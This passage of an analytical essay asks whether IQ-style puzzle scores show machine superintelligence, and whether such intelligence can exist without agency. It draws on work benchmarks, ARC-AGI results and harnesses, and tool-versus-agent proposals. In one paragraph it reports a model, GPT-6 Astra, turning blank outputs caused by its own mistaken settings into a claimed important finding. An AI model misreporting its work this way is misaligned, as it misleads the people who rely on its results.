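Training data could account for much of the rest. Different companies train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A model that has absorbed more of this text will know more about chemistry, history and programming, so it will score higher on all three. This resembles Thomson's explanation of the general factor in people, with pieces of text in place of his bonds. Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size and cost, so removing the time trend doesn't remove this effect. And a company that works hard to improve its results on well-known benchmarks will raise several scores at once.

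Krakauer also describes a much larger analysis, in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation. They call it "achievement" rather than intelligence because the benchmarks mostly seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence. Matrix tests are supposed to assess fluid intelligence, so a general factor of achievement gives little support to conclusions drawn from matrix scores.

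Good evidence supports a general factor among language models, but not the claim that it is the same as the general factor in people. The two factors come from different tests and populations. Krakauer's scale runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, with GPT-4o at 86, and does not include people. His core set also contains no matrix test, so it cannot show how well a matrix score indicates a model's position on the scale.

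### Scores and real work

Employers and schools use intelligence tests because the scores help predict how well people will do later. Krakauer notes that the general factor, whatever it is, strongly predicts people's job performance, education and health. If a matrix score meant the same for a machine, it should help predict how well the machine works.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) gives one reason for doubt. It compared language models' results on ARC-AGI, the puzzles that Chollet designed, with their results elsewhere. People did not reliably prefer the answers of models that solved more puzzles when they compared answers directly. Those models were also not reliably better at practical tasks, such as picking out names from a text or answering programming questions. People's preferences are an imperfect measure of quality, because a confident, friendly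 answer can win votes even if it is wrong. But if puzzle scores reflected a general ability, they should have predicted at least the practical tasks better.

Dhar and colleagues also explain why users need more than an average score to judge when they can rely on a model. If two models each solve half of all tasks, but one solves the easy half while the other succeeds and fails at random, users can rely only on the first, and only for easy tasks.

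The Remote Labor Index measures practical ability more directly. It takes projects that freelancers have already completed for pay and gives them to AI agents, which are models with software that lets them carry out long tasks on a computer. According to Scale AI, which publishes the index, the average project took a person 28.9 hours and was worth $632.60, although half took no more than 11.5 hours. The main measure is the automation rate, the percentage of projects for which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

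Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are the two models with perfect scores on Mensa Norway's puzzles, for which Tracking AI gives an IQ of 151. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports automation rates of 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for the new Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's rate is more than twice that of Fable 5.1, an improvement that the puzzles could not have shown because Fable 5.1 had already solved them all.

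A person with an IQ of 151 who had never used the necessary software would also fail most of the projects, which require 3D models, video, audio and technical drawings. The index compares each agent with a professional in every field, which no single person could match. The low rates are therefore not a reason to conclude that a machine's IQ of 151 means much less than a person's, though they do show that a machine, like a person, can have a perfect puzzle score without professional skill.

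The index may also make AI look more ready for work than it is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they add that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much of a real job, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do whole jobs.

Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the first round, again Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because they may have met mainly the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models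 did better at clearly defined tasks such as programming than at open-ended ones that needed judgement. They had already mastered one task, making basic charts, so Epoch removed it from the test and now partly automates it.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A human researcher could easily set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were blank. A matrix test does not measure the ability to check whether a surprising result comes from one's own mistake.

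Epoch's second round, in November 2026, included newer models. Hong found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

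*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts the same two models in the opposite order. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on its 206 tasks, from fields such as chip design, law and biology, despite being weak at software engineering. In an earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Gaps of two or three points may be too small to matter, but the 17-point gap at Epoch is hard to dismiss. Which model is better depends on the task when their overall ability is this close.

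Defenders of machine IQ scores can fairly reply that people's scores also predict job performance imperfectly. Published estimates of the correlation mostly lie between about 0.3 and 0.5, so the scores account for only about 9 to 25% of the variation in performance. Experience, effort and interest also matter. Many people with an IQ of 130 do mediocre work, and this isn't usually taken to mean that their scores are meaningless. It would be unreasonable to dismiss a machine's score because the machine fails at some tasks.

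With people, however, psychologists know roughly how far off the predictions are. Suppose the correlation between IQ and job performance is 0.4. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average on the test, so the best estimate of their job performance is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average. Individuals vary around this estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person has about an 81% chance of performing better than average.

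Nobody can do this calculation for a language model with an IQ of 130, because nobody has established the correlation for models or their average performance at that score. Researchers could estimate both by giving many models the same matrix problems and the same real work. If models and people with equal matrix scores then did equally good work on average, this would be evidence that the scores mean something similar for both.

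## Whether a system without agency can be superintelligent

Premise 4 is that anything far exceeding people in general intelligence is superintelligent. This would still need a defence even if a matrix score meant the same for a machine as for a person. The premise and the conclusion conflate how well a system performs, how many kinds of task it can do, and whether it has agency. A system can have a great deal of one of these properties and hardly any of the others.

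### Definitions of superintelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known modern definition, any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". By either definition, a program that only solves matrix problems is not superintelligent, however high its score. Bostrom likewise excludes Fritz, a program that plays superb chess but does nothing else.

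Neither definition mentions goals, so neither rules out a superintelligence without agency. But the breadth Bostrom requires may indirectly require agency, because the domains that interest people include running a company, negotiating and doing experiments. All of these take a series of actions that respond to what happens.

A system that only gives advice could arguably master these domains too, but it would then have agency, because it would be choosing actions over time in pursuit of a goal. A person who moves the pieces for a chess engine adds nothing to its play. Similarly, an adviser in a negotiation has to hear each offer and adjust its advice, and the person at the table merely passes on the actions it chooses.

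Premise 4 is easier to defend under a scheme that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. The scheme grades narrow and general systems separately, comparing each system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance | Examples of narrow systems |
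|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish |

If Lott's scale is right, GPT-5.6's score of 136 on his unpublished questions barely makes it a virtuoso at matrix puzzles. Morris and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for general systems at the top level, and in 2023 they placed no general system above "emerging". They grade autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that works by itself.

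Their scheme therefore allows a superhuman narrow system with no agency, and such systems exist. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than any person can, and it has no goals. If the conclusion means only this, it is true, but nobody needed an intelligence test to establish it, because mechanical calculators were already better than people at arithmetic.

### Five systems compared

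| System | Performance | Breadth | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Far above any person at arithmetic | Arithmetic | None |
| Chess engine | Above the world champion | Chess | Only within a game |
| Lovett and Forbus's matrix solver | 75th percentile of American adults | Matrix problems | None |
| Language model answering single questions | Above the average person on matrix tests, uneven elsewhere | Very wide | Almost none |
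| The same model run as an agent | Depends on the task and the software around it | Very wide, including long tasks | Pursues goals that a user sets |

A chess engine is a borderline case. During a game it chooses moves to try to win and responds to its opponent, which fits the definition of agency. But it deals only with a chessboard, and it has no agency when someone asks it to assess a single position.

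Of these five, the language models come closest to what premise 4 requires, because they have the breadth that the others lack. But developers can turn the model in the fourth row into the agent in the fifth without changing the model, by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and a way to act. Agency here depends mostly on how people run the model, so "systems that have no agency" describes one way of using language models.

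### Tools, oracles and services

The view that intelligence needs no goals has a long history among people who worry about controlling AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but has no goal of getting the driver to follow it. Karnofsky thought a much more powerful AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve a purpose and leaving the decision to a person. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), studied a similar proposal called an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.

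Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops the idea further by describing a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge and another check the design, while others develop new services when no existing one fits. Together they could do almost anything people asked for, and do it at a superhuman level, without any one system pursuing goals of its own. The collection resembles the "big switch" that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned about, but it could also handle kinds of problem its developers had not foreseen, because it can add new services to itself.

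Neurology also provides some support. In 1984, Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The patients did almost nothing on their own initiative but became active when prompted, and their intellectual abilities were normal. These cases show that a person can keep the abilities that intelligence tests measure after losing most of the drive to use them. However, the patients could still pursue a goal that someone gave them, so they had lost initiative but not all of their agency.

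The best objection to tools is that agents would perform better. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system which chooses what to read, which calculation to run and which experiment to try will find better answers than one limited to what it is given. Something similar happens even on a matrix test, where BETTERAVEN solved more problems than FAIRAVEN partly because it set itself goals and went back when an approach failed.

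Defenders of oracles can accept this, because an oracle might set itself any number of goals while it works on a question and drop them all when it answers. That may be enough for people who want an AI without lasting goals. But if the system also gathers information and tries things out as it works, it has agency for a limited time, so "superintelligence without lasting goals" is a more defensible phrase than "superintelligence without agency".

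### Intelligence as success in reaching goals

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success in reaching goals. By that definition, a superintelligence without agency looks like a contradiction. They propose testing machines as researchers test animals, with rewards instead of instructions. If a system never acts, a researcher has nothing to reward or measure, and no observation could show whether it is thinking brilliantly or not at all.

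This argument proves less than it seems to, because answering a question is also an action. A matrix problem can count as a very short environment in which the grid is the observation, choosing an option is the action, and the mark is the reward. A language model that answers single questions could do well in every such environment, but it would do badly wherever it had to try something to get the information it needed. Its intelligence by Legg and Hutter's measure would therefore be limited but not zero.

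So both views attribute some intelligence to an oracle, but they differ on how much it loses by being unable to act. Legg and Hutter also mention a drawback of testing with rewards: it mixes up solving a task with learning what the task is. Test designers usually try to keep these separate. Raven's test, for example, comes with exact instructions, so nobody gets credit for working out what to do.

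### Fixed puzzles and games without rules

A matrix test also supplies all the relevant information at once and gives no feedback between questions. If agency requires abilities of its own, a machine could score very highly on such a test without having them. The ARC-AGI tests provide evidence on whether it does, because the early versions consist of fixed puzzles and the latest consists of games.

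*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the tests have developed since Chollet designed the first one. In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average in version 1 and 300 seconds in version 2. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says these versions measure "passive fluid intelligence", which would also be a fair description of what matrix tests measure.

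AI systems have now largely mastered both. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in version 2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results announced on 4 December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and adds that the puzzles came from the hidden part of the test.

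Some of the progress on fixed puzzles may reflect familiarity with this kind of puzzle. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI puzzles use this color code, but the instructions had mentioned neither the code nor the test. The foundation suspects that companies have trained models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps without intending to target the test.

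One strong method for solving these puzzles also uses agents. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for version 2. Several copies of a language model each write a program meant to carry out the hidden rule, run it, and correct it if it fails. Another then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The puzzles don't require agency, but being able to try something and see the result helps solve them, as one would expect from Branwen's argument.

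In version 3, released in March 2026, the test taker plays simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can use at most five keys, press an undo button and select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In an invented example, a player presses a key and sees a small square move. The square changes colour when it touches a striped bar, and the level ends when it enters a frame of the same colour. The next level has two bars and a wall, so the player has to plan a route.

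The foundation says such games require four abilities, which are exploring to get information, building a model of how the game works, deciding what to aim for, and planning and carrying out a series of actions. Matrix problems mostly test the second. Even in these games, the player does not choose the most general goal. AI models are told that they are playing a game and should win, and they have to work out what counts as winning.

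When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 145 on the Mensa Norway IQ test, but its preview version scored 0.4% on the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on Lott's unpublished questions and 7.8% on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company as puzzled by the low score, because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

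Ordinary people had solved all of these games. A person with a matrix IQ of 136 would almost certainly have solved many of them, so the matrix score predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's performance very poorly. This is the best evidence that acting in an unfamiliar setting takes abilities that paper tests don't measure, although OpenAI had another explanation for the low score.

### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

A machine could complete many games by trying everything, so the score depends on how many actions it needs. For each completed level,

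level score = (actions by the human baseline ÷ actions by the AI)².

Because the ratio is squared, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% and not 50%. The score for a game is a weighted average in which later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Actions by the human baseline | Actions by the AI | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
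| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

The AI completes four of the five levels, but its score for the game is (100 + 200 + 75 + 100 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 32%. An AI that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, which can make up for slower play on other levels, but the score for a game cannot exceed 100%. The testers stop an attempt at a level after five times the human number of actions, when completing it would score only 4%.

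The human baseline is higher than an average person's performance. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level is the middle performance among those who completed it, such as the third best of five. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people solved one of the public games, but only six of twelve solved another. "Humans can solve 100% of the games" therefore means that every game can be solved by some people, though a typical person would score well below 100%.

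Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 to $21 a game, based on their fees and an average of nine games per session. The score measures how much a player learns from each move, which is almost the opposite of the quantity of processing that premise 1 equates with intelligence.

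### The model or the harness

OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 on two faults in the official harness, according to ifeng's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its moves but not of the reasons for them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

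OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the model's reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the company's own methods for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these results for games that the public cannot see:

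| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. With the standard harness, the score depended heavily on effort, probably because the model had to work out the game repeatedly and more reasoning helped. The adapter preserved the model's earlier thoughts, so it had much less to work out.

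Constantin is right that many people unfairly compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. But the headline goes too far, because the harness mattered less than the model. With the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The adapter then added 37 points. When OpenAI gave Sol much the same kind of memory, Sol reached only 38.3%, even though it was playing the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

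The results that Faisal reports from 4 December show a similar gap for newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. With the standard harness, Astra comes second to Claude Fable 5.2, so the choice of harness can determine which model scores highest.

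A score belongs to the model alone or to the model with its harness, depending on what the harness contributes. At first the ARC Prize Foundation allowed no special harness in its official results, because a designer who has seen the games can build in strategies for them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% either way. The harness evidently helped with one kind of game but not the other, so part of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the people who wrote it.

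Other harnesses fall in between. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. Comparing these scores with other results favors Schema, because the researchers repeated any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Schema's method of testing hypotheses against evidence would be useful far beyond these games, but people supplied it to the models.

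The provider adapter gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, which human players remember without help, and contains no strategy for games. We treat a person's memory as part of the person when we credit them with a score, so it is reasonable to credit Astra with the 99.9%, as long as "Astra" means the model with its memory. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter explains either behavior.

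The score does not support the argument that superintelligence exists without agency, whether it is credited to the model or to the model with its harness. If the model earned the score, it can explore, plan and pursue a goal. If the harness is included, the combined system is an agent, and the model alone, answering a single question, could not have finished a game.

The games also do not show that Astra far exceeds people. It used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, but scores are capped at 100%, so a player slightly better than the baseline can score the same as one that is vastly better. Matrix tests have the same limitation.

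### Claims that superhuman intelligence is here

In 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI claimed that superhuman intelligence is here. This has been true of narrow systems for decades. For language models, the best support comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. Such a proof is much better evidence that a machine exceeds people than any IQ score, because open problems have no upper limit on difficulty.

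GPT-5.6 Sol could solve an open problem in mathematics and still do badly at games that members of the public could play, so solving such a problem is not evidence of superiority in virtually all domains. Later models have closed that gap, but none of the six that Hong tested in November met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any task. Achiam's claim is therefore false of these models by Bostrom's definition.

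Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made a similar claim about AGI on 6 September, three days after ARC Prize published Astra's results, when he posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* compares Huang's claim to marketing, but it also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten requirements in a bet he made about AGI look more like requirements for superintelligence. That complaint is fair in a dispute about AGI, but it would not defend a claim that superhuman intelligence has arrived, because such a claim should have to meet demanding requirements.

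According to Constantin, ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of AGI. Faisal reports that the organisation is developing a fourth version of the test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. The organisers think the proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on the same abilities as their games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. If they are right, the strongest evidence that machines can exceed people outside narrow tasks comes from systems that used agency.
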